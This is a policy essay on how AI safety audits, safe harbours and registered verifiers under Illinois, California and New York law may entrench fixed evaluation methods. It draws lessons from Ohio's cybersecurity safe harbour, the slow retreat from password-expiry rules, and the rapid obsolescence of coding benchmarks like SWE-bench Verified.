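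An auditor might avoid the question by accepting any framework that mentions evaluations and confirming that some took place. The Act makes this harder because the section the auditor checks also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer has announced that its model gives beginners no meaningful help with biological weapons, the auditor needs a reason to believe it before signing a compliance report. The Act excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, but to judge what was reasonable, the auditor again has to ask what competent developers normally do.

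#### Evidence

Auditors usually check work after it is done, so they favour work that leaves records they can retrace. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 30% of the questions on a benchmark correctly. If the auditor may run the model, it can pick 100 of the questions at random and repeat them, which might take an afternoon. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so if the report is accurate, the auditor's score should fall between roughly 21% and 39% about 95% of the time. A result of 45% would need an explanation.

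An auditor could not quickly repeat the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, so they could only read its protocol and records. An experienced red-teamer's opinion that a model seems harmless is even harder to check, although it may be better evidence than the benchmark.

Two details of the Illinois Act give scores a further advantage. Developers must provide the summaries of their assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", and a number fits such a format better than an expert's reasoning. The Act also lets a developer bar auditors from copying or removing materials, limit their note-taking, and require them to work on its premises. These precautions make sense for dangerous information, but auditors working under them will prefer evidence they can verify quickly on site.

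#### Protection from blame

After a disaster, people will ask what the auditor did. It usually helps an auditor to show that it relied on the same tests as the rest of its industry, though the tugboat case shows that this isn't a complete defence.

Let *m* be the probability that a test misses a real danger and *L* the damage to the auditor if it does. An auditor who cares only about its own position will choose the familiar test over the new one whenever

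*m*(familiar) × *L*(familiar) < *m*(new) × *L*(new)

Suppose a familiar test misses 4% of dangers and a new one misses 2%, but a miss does three times as much damage to the auditor if it relied on the new test. The auditor's expected loss is 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 with the familiar test and 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 with the new one, so it picks the familiar test, even though that test misses twice as many dangers. The auditor would switch only if a miss with the new test did less than twice as much damage to it as a miss with the familiar one.

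The numbers are invented, and real auditors also care about their reputation for competence and about not helping to cause a catastrophe. An auditor with strong technical staff might see an advantage in being first with a better test. Nobody will know which of these incentives will prevail for frontier AI at least until the first Illinois reports come out. But all three needs give auditors a reason to choose a test with a name, a fixed procedure and a score, even if no auditor has a view on which test is best.

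Developers have their own reasons to go along with this. A developer chooses and pays its auditor. The Act forbids either side to hold a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result, but the developer can still hire a different firm next year. This could make auditors lenient and leave methods open. It could equally lead both sides to settle on familiar tests, which give the developer a predictable result and the auditor a record it can defend. Those audits would look rigorous but might miss the same dangers every year.

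### Who writes the audit criteria

Illinois's audit clause does not specify who should write the standards it relies on. It does require auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Few organisations can show that, and an auditor with several clients would reuse its checklist from one to the next.

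Each report must describe the audit's methodology, and developers must publish the reports, so other auditors will be able to copy what worked. The public will see less than the full audit record, because developers may redact the reports and the Act exempts auditors' working papers from freedom of information requests once the state has them.

California has started by regulating the auditors. In September 2026, according to CIO Dive, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, and SB 813, which concerns organisations that verify AI systems. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) described an earlier version of AB 1405 as setting minimum standards for AI audits carried out under any state statute. Under the March 2026 version, auditors would also have to follow industry standards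 and avoid conflicts of interest, and the Government Operations Agency would handle reports of misconduct, according to AGORA's machine-written summary, *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

Like the scores that the EU AI Office is developing for external evaluators, these rules concern the auditor's conduct and don't prescribe an evaluation. Their reference to industry standards could still lead to a prescribed evaluation. Once a standard for auditing frontier models exists, registered auditors will have a strong reason to use it, because they would want to show that they had followed a published standard if they were reported for misconduct. California's SB 53 doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor, so for frontier developers an auditor's place on the state's register may matter most as proof of competence in Illinois.

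New York has the most direct way to specify methods. The final RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). If the office used that authority to define what counts as describing an evaluation "in detail", its definition would shape frameworks well beyond New York, because a developer publishes one framework for everybody.

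### A federal test

MLex (2026) reported on 10 September that developers and Newsom both want Congress to replace this patchwork with nationwide standards, but that federal legislation has stalled. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that federal agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them, and has suggested drawing on best practices "emerging from industry commitments". Under that plan, the twelve companies' habits could become federal requirements. The group criticizes SB 53 for lacking a way to update itself. The state's Department of Technology reviews the law annually, but only its definitions of who and what it applies to. A law that names no evaluations has little in it that can go out of date, but it also gives officials no way to require better ones.

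Illinois requires state officials to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet four conditions. A developer may choose to comply with one of these instead of the Illinois Act, but failing to meet it then violates the Act. Federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary could therefore become legally binding in Illinois on a developer that chooses it. California has a similar clause, but it covers only incident reporting.

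If Congress made release depend on the government's own evaluation of each model, the government would be setting the method of proof from the start. Every developer would prepare for the same set of tests, as the truck makers did, and private methods of proof would be useful only as practice. The government would gain evidence that doesn't come from the developer, and it could keep some tests secret or vary them, as EPA did after Volkswagen. Much would depend on whether officials could change the tests as quickly as the models changed.

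Such a scheme wouldn't automatically replace the audits in Illinois, because one of the four conditions is that the federal document must require independent third-party audits of a developer's assessment of catastrophic risks. If the federal rule required only government tests, a developer would have to pass them and still hire an auditor, and the government's result would be about the safest evidence that auditor could rely on.

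## Safe harbours: Ohio's cybersecurity law and California's SB 813

An Illinois auditor may prefer familiar tests, but Illinois doesn't reward a developer for running them. A safe harbour would, by giving full or partial legal protection to firms that follow a named method or standard. Other firms may use any method, but if something goes wrong they have to persuade a court that their method was good enough. Following the standard is legally voluntary, but how voluntary it is in practice depends on how much the protection is worth.

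### What the protection is worth

Suppose a developer can run one of two evaluations before releasing a model. They cost the same, but one is on an official list and the other is newer, better and unlisted. The figures in this example are invented.

- If the developer runs the listed evaluation and fixes what it finds, the model has a 0.8% chance of later causing $500 million of damage. With the unlisted evaluation the chance is 0.4%.
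- If the damage happens, the developer has a 10% chance of having to pay for it with the safe harbour and a 50% chance without.
- In either case the developer also loses $100 million in business, which no safe harbour covers.

If *p* is the probability of the damage, *w* the chance of having to pay, *D* the damage and *S* the lost business, the developer's expected cost is

*p* × (*S* + *w* × *D*)

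With the listed evaluation this comes to 0.008 × (100 + 50), or $1.2 million. With the unlisted one it is 0.004 × (100 + 250), or $1.4 million. The developer therefore picks the listed evaluation, which leaves the public facing twice the risk. Without a safe harbour, the listed evaluation would cost the developer 0.008 × 350, or $2.8 million, so it would pick the unlisted one.

The developer switches to the unlisted evaluation only when *p* × 350 falls below 1.2, which means a *p* below about 0.34%. The unlisted evaluation therefore has to cut the risk by at least 57% compared with the listed one, and most improvements in testing are smaller than that. If four successive improvements each remove a fifth of the remaining risk, the first three together cut it by 49%, and the developer still prefers the listed test. The fourth is enough to change the developer's choice, but by then the people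 who designed the first three may have given up for lack of customers.

A developer could also run both evaluations and keep the protection. Its expected cost would then be 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million, so it would pay up to $0.6 million for the second evaluation. If that evaluation cost $1 million, the developer would skip it, even though the evaluation would prevent $2 million of expected damage.

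The protection matters less when a catastrophe would ruin the company whatever a court decided, since lost business would then outweigh the legal bill. The safe harbour also gives a firm that would otherwise have done very little a reason to do at least what is on the list, a benefit the example leaves out.

### Ohio's data protection law

Ohio wrote its law for those firms. According to LexisNexis' *Ohio Law Provides Legal Safe Harbor for Compliant Cybersecurity Programs*, Ohio was the first state to reward businesses for good security practice instead of punishing them for departing from a set framework. The law took effect on 2 November 2018.

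The protection is an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim if the defendant can prove it. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business may use it against a tort claim alleging that poor security led to a data breach. The business has to show that it created, maintained and complied with a written security programme. The programme must "reasonably conform" to a recognised framework, and its scale must suit the firm's size, activities, data and resources, and the cost of security tools. The defence doesn't cover claims for breach of contract.

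The law recognises six general frameworks, and a business may combine them. Three are NIST documents, including its cybersecurity framework. The others are the federal government's assessment scheme for cloud services (FedRAMP), the Center for Internet Security's controls and the ISO/IEC 27000 family of international standards. Businesses subject to certain federal laws, such as the health privacy act HIPAA, can qualify by following the security requirements of those laws in full. A business that relies on the payment card industry's standard must also follow one of the six general frameworks.

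These are mostly methods of control, and they leave businesses considerable discretion. *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, an analysis from Cleveland State University's law school, notes that a business can tailor its programme to its size, scope and resources. But a court applying the defence compares the programme with a document written by a standards body instead of judging reasonable care for itself. The Ohio legislature thus moved from an outcome duty to an expected method in a single statute.

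To deal with ageing methods, the law refers to the "current version" of each framework. When a body such as NIST publishes a final revision, a business has one year from publication to conform to it. If a business combines several frameworks and more than one changes, the year runs from the latest revision. A business that stays with an old version past the deadline loses the defence. This gives firms a reason to update that a safe harbour tied to one fixed text would not.

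The defence covers only frameworks already on the list, and the law has no clause accepting equivalents. A business that adopted a better new framework would have no defence under this law until the legislature added that framework, however good its security was. It could still argue that its security was reasonable, but without the advantage the law gives to businesses that use a listed framework.

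It is harder to tell whether the law has made data safer. Businesses don't have to register their programmes or report on them, so the state collects no figures under the law on how many have adopted a framework or whether those that did have fewer breaches. A business needs the defence only after a breach and a lawsuit, and a case that settles early leaves no ruling on what "reasonably conform" means. Ohio's law is a useful model for drafting a safe harbour that stays current as the standards it cites are revised, but it isn't evidence that the incentive improves security. An AI version would also have less to refer to, because most AI evaluations lack the kind of bodies that maintain and revise security frameworks.

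### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 was California's attempt at a similar safe harbour for AI. It began much stronger than Ohio's but had lost almost all of its protection by the time Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured somebody or damaged property, certification would have been an affirmative defence against all claims except those of intentional misconduct. *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, called this "near total immunity". It noted that the defence would also cover companies that used a certified product. In its example, a firm noticed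 serious faults in a certified self-driving system and put the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the firm or the developer.

The committee also argued that developers would do just enough to get certified and then stop looking for new dangers, which it called a "check-the-box" approach. In its view, SB 1047 would have set a minimum level of safety, while SB 813 set a maximum. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, added that a company that had followed a good standard didn't need a special defence, because courts could already take that into account.

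McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless it found admissible evidence to the contrary. By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption either. *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026), the official analysis of that version, doesn't explain the removal, and its costs section still describes the presumption. The most likely reason is opposition from consumer groups and plaintiffs' lawyers, whose main argument the Judiciary Committee had largely accepted. Cost may also have played a part, since the Senate's fiscal analysts had warned that the presumption could lead to more and longer court cases.

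TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, complained that the new version, without the protection, "lacks clear incentives". A verifier could certify a model, but the certificate would not help the developer in court.

A July amendment to SB 813 restored a little protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) records that, under the amendment, an auditor's examination of a model under a published standard would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. At that stage, a new state commission was to write two tiers of voluntary standards, a minimum for complying with state law and an advanced one for developers who went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce asked whether these would become "de facto regulatory benchmarks". The Assembly's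 appropriations analysts expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars, and by 24 August the legislature had dropped both the commission and the tiers but kept the clause about lawsuits.

The table applies the earlier example to each version. The chances of having to pay are again invented. The last column shows how much an evaluation outside the favoured scheme would have to cut risk for the developer to choose it.

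| Version | What certification or an audit did in court | Assumed chance of paying | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeated the claim, except for intentional misconduct | 10% | 57% |
| May 2025 | Created a presumption of reasonable care | 25% | 36% |
| January 2026 | Nothing specified | 50% | None |
| September 2026, as signed | Counts as relevant evidence | 40% | 14% |

In this example, the unlisted evaluation that halved the risk would have lost only under the March 2025 version. A legislature can therefore still reward testing without discouraging better tests, if the reward is small. But fewer firms will choose to be tested at all for a small reward.

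### What the signed law does

The text that Newsom signed, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), calls the verifiers independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The state's Government Operations Agency designates AI auditors as IVOs for their expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the metrics for doing so. SB 1047 would have had the same agency write safety guidance. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for choosing IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them.

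Each applicant proposes its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies", and the agency decides whether the applicant qualifies. The law itself lists no tests. IVOs may assess any AI system or model, so their work isn't limited to frontier developers or catastrophic risks. They can't demand access to a model, and nobody has to hire an IVO. A developer that does hire one may pay the market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result.

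Unlike earlier versions, the law also doesn't let IVOs certify a model as safe. The agency must publish a statement that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the senator's office, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework".

The remaining legal benefit, the evidence clause, is weak. A judge could probably have considered an audit anyway, as the Consumer Attorneys had pointed out. The clause covers the fact that an audit took place, so a plaintiff might use the same audit to show that a developer knew about a danger and still released the model.

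The clause could encourage drift because it applies to an audit done "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter", but the law never defines how the agency identifies a standard. Working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, will help identify the standards. If they settle on a short list, an audit under any other method would fall outside the clause. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, similarly warned in a letter quoted in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) that the undefined standards could turn voluntary audits into "a de facto expectation". A developer without an audit would have to explain to a jury why it had skipped one. The law limits this effect by barring liability based solely on failure to follow a standard.

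Otherwise the incentive is commercial. A developer might hire an IVO to reassure customers or government buyers, and the Judiciary Committee suggested in 2025 that trust alone might be enough of an incentive. Connecticut chose a somewhat stronger legal incentive. Its legislature passed a pilot programme with up to five IVOs, in which verified companies gain "evidentiary support" in civil lawsuits, according to Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. A research institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot, so Connecticut should learn more about its scheme than Ohio can about its own.

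### Can competing verifiers keep methods up to date?

Supporters mainly argue that IVOs could adapt faster than legislation. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that technical requirements in a statute risk becoming obsolete before anyone implements them. Fathom argues that IVOs would keep revising their standards and tests as the technology developed. It also argues that verification would give developers an advantage over competitors, so companies would compete to be safer.

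The bill's history supports the first half of this. It took almost a year and a half to get from the March 2025 version to the Governor's signature, and generations of models came out in that time. The signed law would let an IVO move much faster. An IVO must report changes to the information in its application once a year, and the text doesn't require it to get approval first, though the agency could add that condition in its procedures.

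The second half depends on who chooses the verifier. Developers choose and pay, and the Judiciary Committee expected verifiers to lower their standards to win clients. This was a powerful objection to the 2025 versions, because every certificate would have brought the same legal protection, so developers would have had no legal reason to pay for a strict verifier. The signed law weakens the objection, because an audit's value now depends on how much a judge, a customer or an insurer trusts it, and an audit from a verifier known for passing everybody would be worth little. That assumes these people can tell a strict audit from a lenient one, which is difficult when the dangers in question are rare. If they can't, verifiers can still win clients by being lenient.

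Verifiers could also converge on one checklist. Fathom estimated in 2025 that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify. Once the agency has approved the first applicant, the second has an obvious reason to propose similar benchmarks. The law also encourages convergence by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, for the sake of "consistency, comparability, and reliability". TechNet fears the opposite, a patchwork in which California, Connecticut and perhaps Ohio, where legislators have proposed their own IVO scheme, each expect different practices. But a verifier with clients in all three states would want one method that satisfied all of them, so the patchwork might also lead verifiers to converge.

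Fathom seems to welcome this. In the same letter, it promises constantly evolving methods and predicts that the IVO model could create "a de facto national standard". The two aims are compatible only if all the verifiers revise the standard together, in which case competition isn't what keeps the methods evolving. Fathom cited three successful precedents to the Senate: the Financial Accounting Standards Board, NIST's cybersecurity frameworks and LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings. In each, one body writes a standard that many others use. These precedents are good evidence that experts outside a legislature can maintain a standard, but they don't show that rival verifiers will improve one.

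A federal law could set the methods centrally. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill under which a federal centre would license IVOs and set their standards of practice, and large developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year. This would guarantee demand for verifiers, but how freely they could differ in their methods would depend on how detailed the centre's standards were.

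California's IVOs must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of their methods, starting no earlier than 12 months after designation. If the agency uses all the time it has, the first summaries will arrive in 2029. Comparing them would show whether the verifiers had copied each other and, after a few years, whether their methods had changed. The agency might find it hard to act on these findings. The 2025 bill would have let the Attorney General remove a verifier whose methods new technology had made obsolete. The signed law omits that ground, so the agency would have to treat outdated methods as a sign of incompetence or a failure to follow appropriate standards.

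## Password expiry: how a piece of guidance outlived its evidence

A method can stay in use long after a verifier or regulator finds that it is out of date. One example is password expiry, the rule that users must choose a new password every few months. Officials recommended it and auditors checked for it. Researchers later found evidence against it and officials withdrew the advice, but many organisations kept the rule.

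### A probability and its rules of thumb

Password expiry goes back at least to the National Bureau of Standards' *Password Usage* (1985), a standard for American federal agencies. It set a maximum password lifetime of one year and called for the shortest practical lifetime. The argument for expiry is that replacing a stolen password with one "totally independent of the old password" ends the thief's access. This argument fails if the new password resembles the old one.

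The Bureau later became NIST. In June 2004, NIST published its *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2004), which it revised in 2006. For the second of four security levels, the guideline required that an attacker who knew only a username have at most a 1 in 16,384 (2^14) chance of guessing the password during its lifetime. This was close to a purely outcome-based rule, because agencies could trade off password length, content rules, limits on failed attempts, and password lifetime.

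Nobody can observe that probability directly, so NIST offered entropy, measured in bits, as a proxy. Each extra bit doubles the estimated number of guesses. A user-chosen password got 4 bits for its first character, 2 for each of the next seven, and 1.5 for each of the next twelve. Requiring capitals and symbols added 6 bits, and checking the password against a dictionary of common ones added up to 6 more.

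Under a composition rule, an eight-character password has an estimated 4 + 14 + 6 = 24 bits of entropy. The permitted number of guesses is 2^24 / 2^14 = 1,024. If the system locks an account for a day after six failures, an attacker gets six guesses a day, so the password has to change after about 170 days. With twelve characters, the estimate rises to 30 bits, which allows 65,536 guesses and a lifetime of almost 30 years. An agency could have avoided expiry in practice by requiring four more characters.

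NIST's worked examples allowed long intervals between password changes. In one, users changed a randomly assigned password every ten years. In another, users changed passwords every two years, and accounts were locked for a day after six failed attempts. The US Railroad Retirement Board's policy, quoted by the blogger lukenotricks (2009), repeated the second example as a combination that would satisfy NIST. The Board described the example accurately, but an agency that copied it would no longer need to do the calculation.

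NIST had little evidence for the proxy and said so. It wrote that "we do not have much data" on the passwords people choose under particular rules. It started instead from experiments, published in 1951, in which people guessed the next letter of an English text, and it called the result "a very rough rule of thumb". It also predicted that users would put the capital letter first and replace "s" with "$", but it still credited the composition rule with 6 bits.

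### How 90 days became the expected answer

NIST's examples don't explain the 90-day rule that many office workers remember. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) explains that many people considered 90 days a reasonable compromise, short enough that a password would change before attackers could guess it by brute force and long enough for users to tolerate.

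The figure became a requirement in the payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, which businesses that handle card data must follow under their contracts. Cloudaware's *8.3.9 If passwords/passphrases are used as the only authentication factor* quotes version 3.2.1, which required them to change passwords "at least once every 90 days". An assessor can check that by looking at one setting, whereas checking a guessing probability means estimating how users choose passwords.

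German guidance was vaguer. In 2019 the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised changing passwords "at appropriate intervals", but a third of the companies surveyed that year still used exactly 90 days. Their policies as a whole varied more. *Please do not use !?_ or your License Plate Number* (2021), which reports the 2019 survey, found that at most seven of 64 policies matched on password age, complexity and minimum length.

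### Testing the assumption

In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested whether expiry shuts out an attacker who already has a password, in the first such analysis they knew of. They obtained 51,141 hashes (scrambled passwords) from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina. The accounts dated from 2004 to 2009, when the university required a new password every three months, with at least eight characters including a letter, a digit and a symbol.

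The researchers cracked as many hashes as they could, which gave them 7,752 accounts with a known password that the user had later replaced. They then wrote a program that tried to guess the later password by making small changes to the earlier one, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2" or moving a block of digits. They used four fifths of the accounts to work out which changes to try first and tested the program on the remaining fifth, rotating the groups.

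- An attacker who could test guesses offline, for example against a stolen encrypted file, would find the later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average.
- An attacker guessing at a login page would succeed in 13% of accounts within five guesses and 18% within ten.
- If a user had already made one such small change, the offline attack found a later password in 63% of accounts.

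The sample leaves out accounts whose passwords the researchers could not crack, which probably belonged to more careful users. If the attack had failed on every omitted account, the 41% would fall to about 31% of all accounts, still a large share. The study also has no comparison group without expiry, so it can't show whether the rule led people to choose weaker passwords in the first place. An attacker limited to five guesses at a login page failed on 87% of accounts, so expiry did lock some attackers out.

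The argument for dropping expiry therefore depends on the rule's side effects and on how quickly attackers act. Gerlitz and colleagues cite a study in which attackers had used half of the stolen credentials within twelve hours. If a password is stolen at a random point in a 90-day cycle, the chance that it expires within twelve hours is 0.5/90, or about 0.6%. Against a patient attacker, the rule cuts access to 45 days on average, provided the attacker can't guess the next password or set up another way in. Four of the survey's participants said that employees had written passwords down when they had to keep changing them, and that their companies had dropped the rule for this reason. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) reviewed the wider research and traced the usual rules to the security concerns of an earlier period.

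### NIST changes its mind

NIST removed the advice from a draft in 2016 and published the final text in June 2017. *BSI Password Recommendation* (von Stetten, 2025) quotes the new sentence, under which systems "SHOULD NOT" require people to change passwords periodically. NIST explained in the frequently asked questions for *NIST Special Publication 800-63* that users make common, predictable changes that attackers can also make, so expiry gives "a false sense of security". Users should still change a password when there is evidence that somebody has stolen it.

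NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, the 2025 revision, goes further and says systems "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically". In NIST's vocabulary, "should not" is a recommendation and "shall not" is a requirement. NIST also replaced its entropy estimates with an approach based mainly on length, because the entropy of passwords people choose themselves is hard to estimate.

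NIST started with an outcome and left agencies to choose the method, but twenty-one years later it prohibited one of the methods outright. This suggests that once a method has become customary, returning to a neutral outcome duty may not be enough to remove it, and the regulator may have to name the method again to forbid it. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, Hickford (2024) asked NIST to be blunter still by adding the sentence "Passwords SHALL NOT expire", because many security professionals he had worked with still believed that NIST recommended expiry.

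### Measuring the lag

| Date | Event | Years after the 2010 study |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | NIST advises against expiry | About 7 |
| February 2020 | The BSI does the same | About 9 |
| March 2022 | The payment card standard allows an alternative | About 11 |
| January 2023 | 45% of surveyed German companies still use expiry | About 12 |
| 2025 | NIST forbids expiry in its own guidelines | About 15 |

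SECURITM dates version 4.0 of the payment card standard to March 2022, nearly five years after NIST's reversal. Where users log in with only a password, a business may now either require a new one every 90 days or have software continually analyse the security of accounts and decide on access in real time. The PCI Security Standards Council explains in an FAQ that the rule doesn't apply where users also need a second factor, such as a code from a phone. But the assessor then has to document why it doesn't apply.

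The new version also states the rule's objective, which according to WithPCI's *8.3.9 If passwords/passphrases are used as the only authentication factor* is that nobody can use a stolen password indefinitely without detection. Under the standard's "customized approach", a form of equivalence clause, a business may use its own method if it shows that the method meets this objective. A business that changes its passwords every 90 days complies without having to show this, even though the North Carolina results suggest that a thief could often work out the next password.

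The German survey gives the best measure of practice. Gerlitz and colleagues recruited companies through the BSI's newsletter in 2020, 2022 and 2023 and compared them with companies recruited the same way in 2019, before the BSI changed its advice. The share describing a policy with expiry fell from 72.2% in 2019 to 35.0% in 2023 on the same open question, and the share using a 90-day rule fell from 33.3% to 6.2%. The researchers asked directly about expiry only in 2023, when 45% said they used it. The paper's conclusion reports a fall from 72.2% to 45%, which mixes the two questions and probably understates the change.

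The samples were small, with 54 companies in 2019 and 80 in 2023, and they weren't the same companies. Newsletter readers are also likely to follow official advice more closely than most, so the real lag may be longer. Even among these readers, a quarter did not know about the BSI's change after eight months. The BSI's guidance is one route to a security certificate that lasts three years, with yearly audits, so Gerlitz and colleagues expected changes to reach industry within three years. The 2023 survey took place three years after the change.

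Some of this delay would have happened even without a rule holding companies back. Gerlitz and colleagues compare it with the slow move away from MD5, a method of scrambling stored passwords that was known by 2008 to be broken but was still the default in about 27% of the content management systems that researchers examined in 2018. Encrypted web connections spread faster, from about 32% of pages visited in Firefox in 2015 to nearly 80% of servers in 2022, partly because a new service gave away the necessary certificates.

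### Why companies kept the rule

In 2023, 36 participants explained why their company still used expiry.

| Cause | What participants said |
|---|---|
| Belief that it helps | 17 gave security as the reason, about half of them only vaguely |
| Official requirements | 5, one of them citing rules for classified data |
| Management or internal policy | 4, including a chief executive who overruled the security department |
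| No working alternative | 4 |
| Customers and their compliance rules | 3 |
| Auditors | 1, whose company was dropping expiry but wrote that "the auditor still has to be convinced" |

Nearly half of them therefore kept the rule because they thought it worked. That belief is partly habit and partly reasonable, since expiry does stop some attackers. Public campaigns reinforce the belief. Many media outlets still urge people to change their passwords every 1 February, according to *Why the "Change Your Password Day" is Outdated from a Research Perspective* from HGI, a research institute at Ruhr University Bochum.

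About a third of the companies kept password expiry because an authority, a customer or their own management demanded it. These companies could have agreed with the research without being free to act on it. Participants also mentioned the payment card standard, which Ohio's safe harbour recognises. A company that has to satisfy two bodies will generally keep the stricter rule when they disagree, so NIST's reversal could not free a business from expiry if its card contract still required a password change every 90 days.

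None of the answers Gerlitz and colleagues report mentioned an insurer, but the question was open-ended, so this is weak evidence that insurers don't matter. The survey also can't isolate the effect of software defaults. Several companies managed logins through Microsoft's Active Directory, and Gerlitz and colleagues suggest that better defaults in such central software could speed up changes. Older systems clearly played a part. One company kept expiry because its system limited passwords to eight characters, and another used it to get rid of passwords scrambled with old methods.

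The BSI's replacement for password expiry was also harder to implement. Any administrator could set an expiry date, but the BSI now wanted companies to detect stolen passwords, for example by noticing logins from two places at once, and its advice on how to do this was vague. Of 66 participants who answered a question about detection, 25 said their company had no technical checks. They mostly blamed a lack of time, money or staff, or found the tools too complicated.

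### How far the comparison goes

Password expiry is a security control, while the AI rules in question mostly concern how to show that a model is safe. An outdated control protects people less than they think, but an outdated evaluation also misleads the official who relies on it to judge a model. Outdated evaluations are also harder to expose. Researchers could test expiry by cracking passwords and counting successes, but they have no similar count for catastrophes. NIST reversed its guidance seven years after the North Carolina study, which provided unusually clear evidence. Such evidence may never arrive for an AI evaluation that has stopped working, and AI tests can go out of date far faster than password rules did.

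Other differences should make outdated guidance easier to correct in AI. Password rules reached millions of organisations, many with nobody who reads security research, whereas the most capable models come from a handful of companies, which regulators can telephone in a day. Their staff know the weaknesses of the tests they run, so lack of awareness, which slowed many German companies, should matter little. Developers also pay for their evaluations, so they have a reason to argue against useless ones, while password expiry mostly burdened employees, who had no say in the rule.

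AI developers are likely to face demands from third parties, as organizations did with password expiry. A large developer may have to satisfy the EU AI Office, an Illinois auditor and its own published framework at once, and if one of them drops an evaluation, the others may still expect it. With so few developers, the officials and auditors could agree on a change quickly if they talked to each other. But each developer would then need a replacement it could run, and replacing a benchmark with an uplift study that takes months is much harder than replacing a 90-day password timer with login monitoring.

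## How quickly AI evaluations go out of date

Password expiry stayed in official advice for decades, but some tests of AI models have gone out of date in less time than a legislature takes to pass a bill. The clearest examples measure general capability, mostly at programming. No law names these tests, but they give some idea of what would happen if a law did.

### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. In August 2024, OpenAI published a cleaned-up version called SWE-bench Verified. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed fair. Developers soon routinely quoted the score when they released a new model.

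OpenAI stopped reporting the score on 23 February 2026, 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, the hidden tests rejected correct work. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Second, models had been trained on some of the answers. The problems come from public code that developers use for training, and every model OpenAI probed, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for certain problems.

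These faults distort the score in opposite directions. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers could hardly have scored above 84%. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the last six months, which might have looked like a slowdown in AI. But GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes it had seen in training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

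OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and software engineers working separately found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and retracted its recommendation, five months after making it.

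If 30% of the tasks were broken and a model passed 80.3% of all tasks, then it passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the benchmark. This may be partly because some tests accepted incomplete fixes.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in how people read them. Its first audit also covered only problems that were hard for its own model. But it published examples that others can check and admitted that its own recommendation had been wrong.

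### Running out of long tasks

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model is expected to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR estimates the horizon by having models attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and fitting a curve to their success rates.

METR introduced its time-horizon method in March 2025. By January 2026 the method needed harder tasks, so METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On 8 May, just over three months later, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

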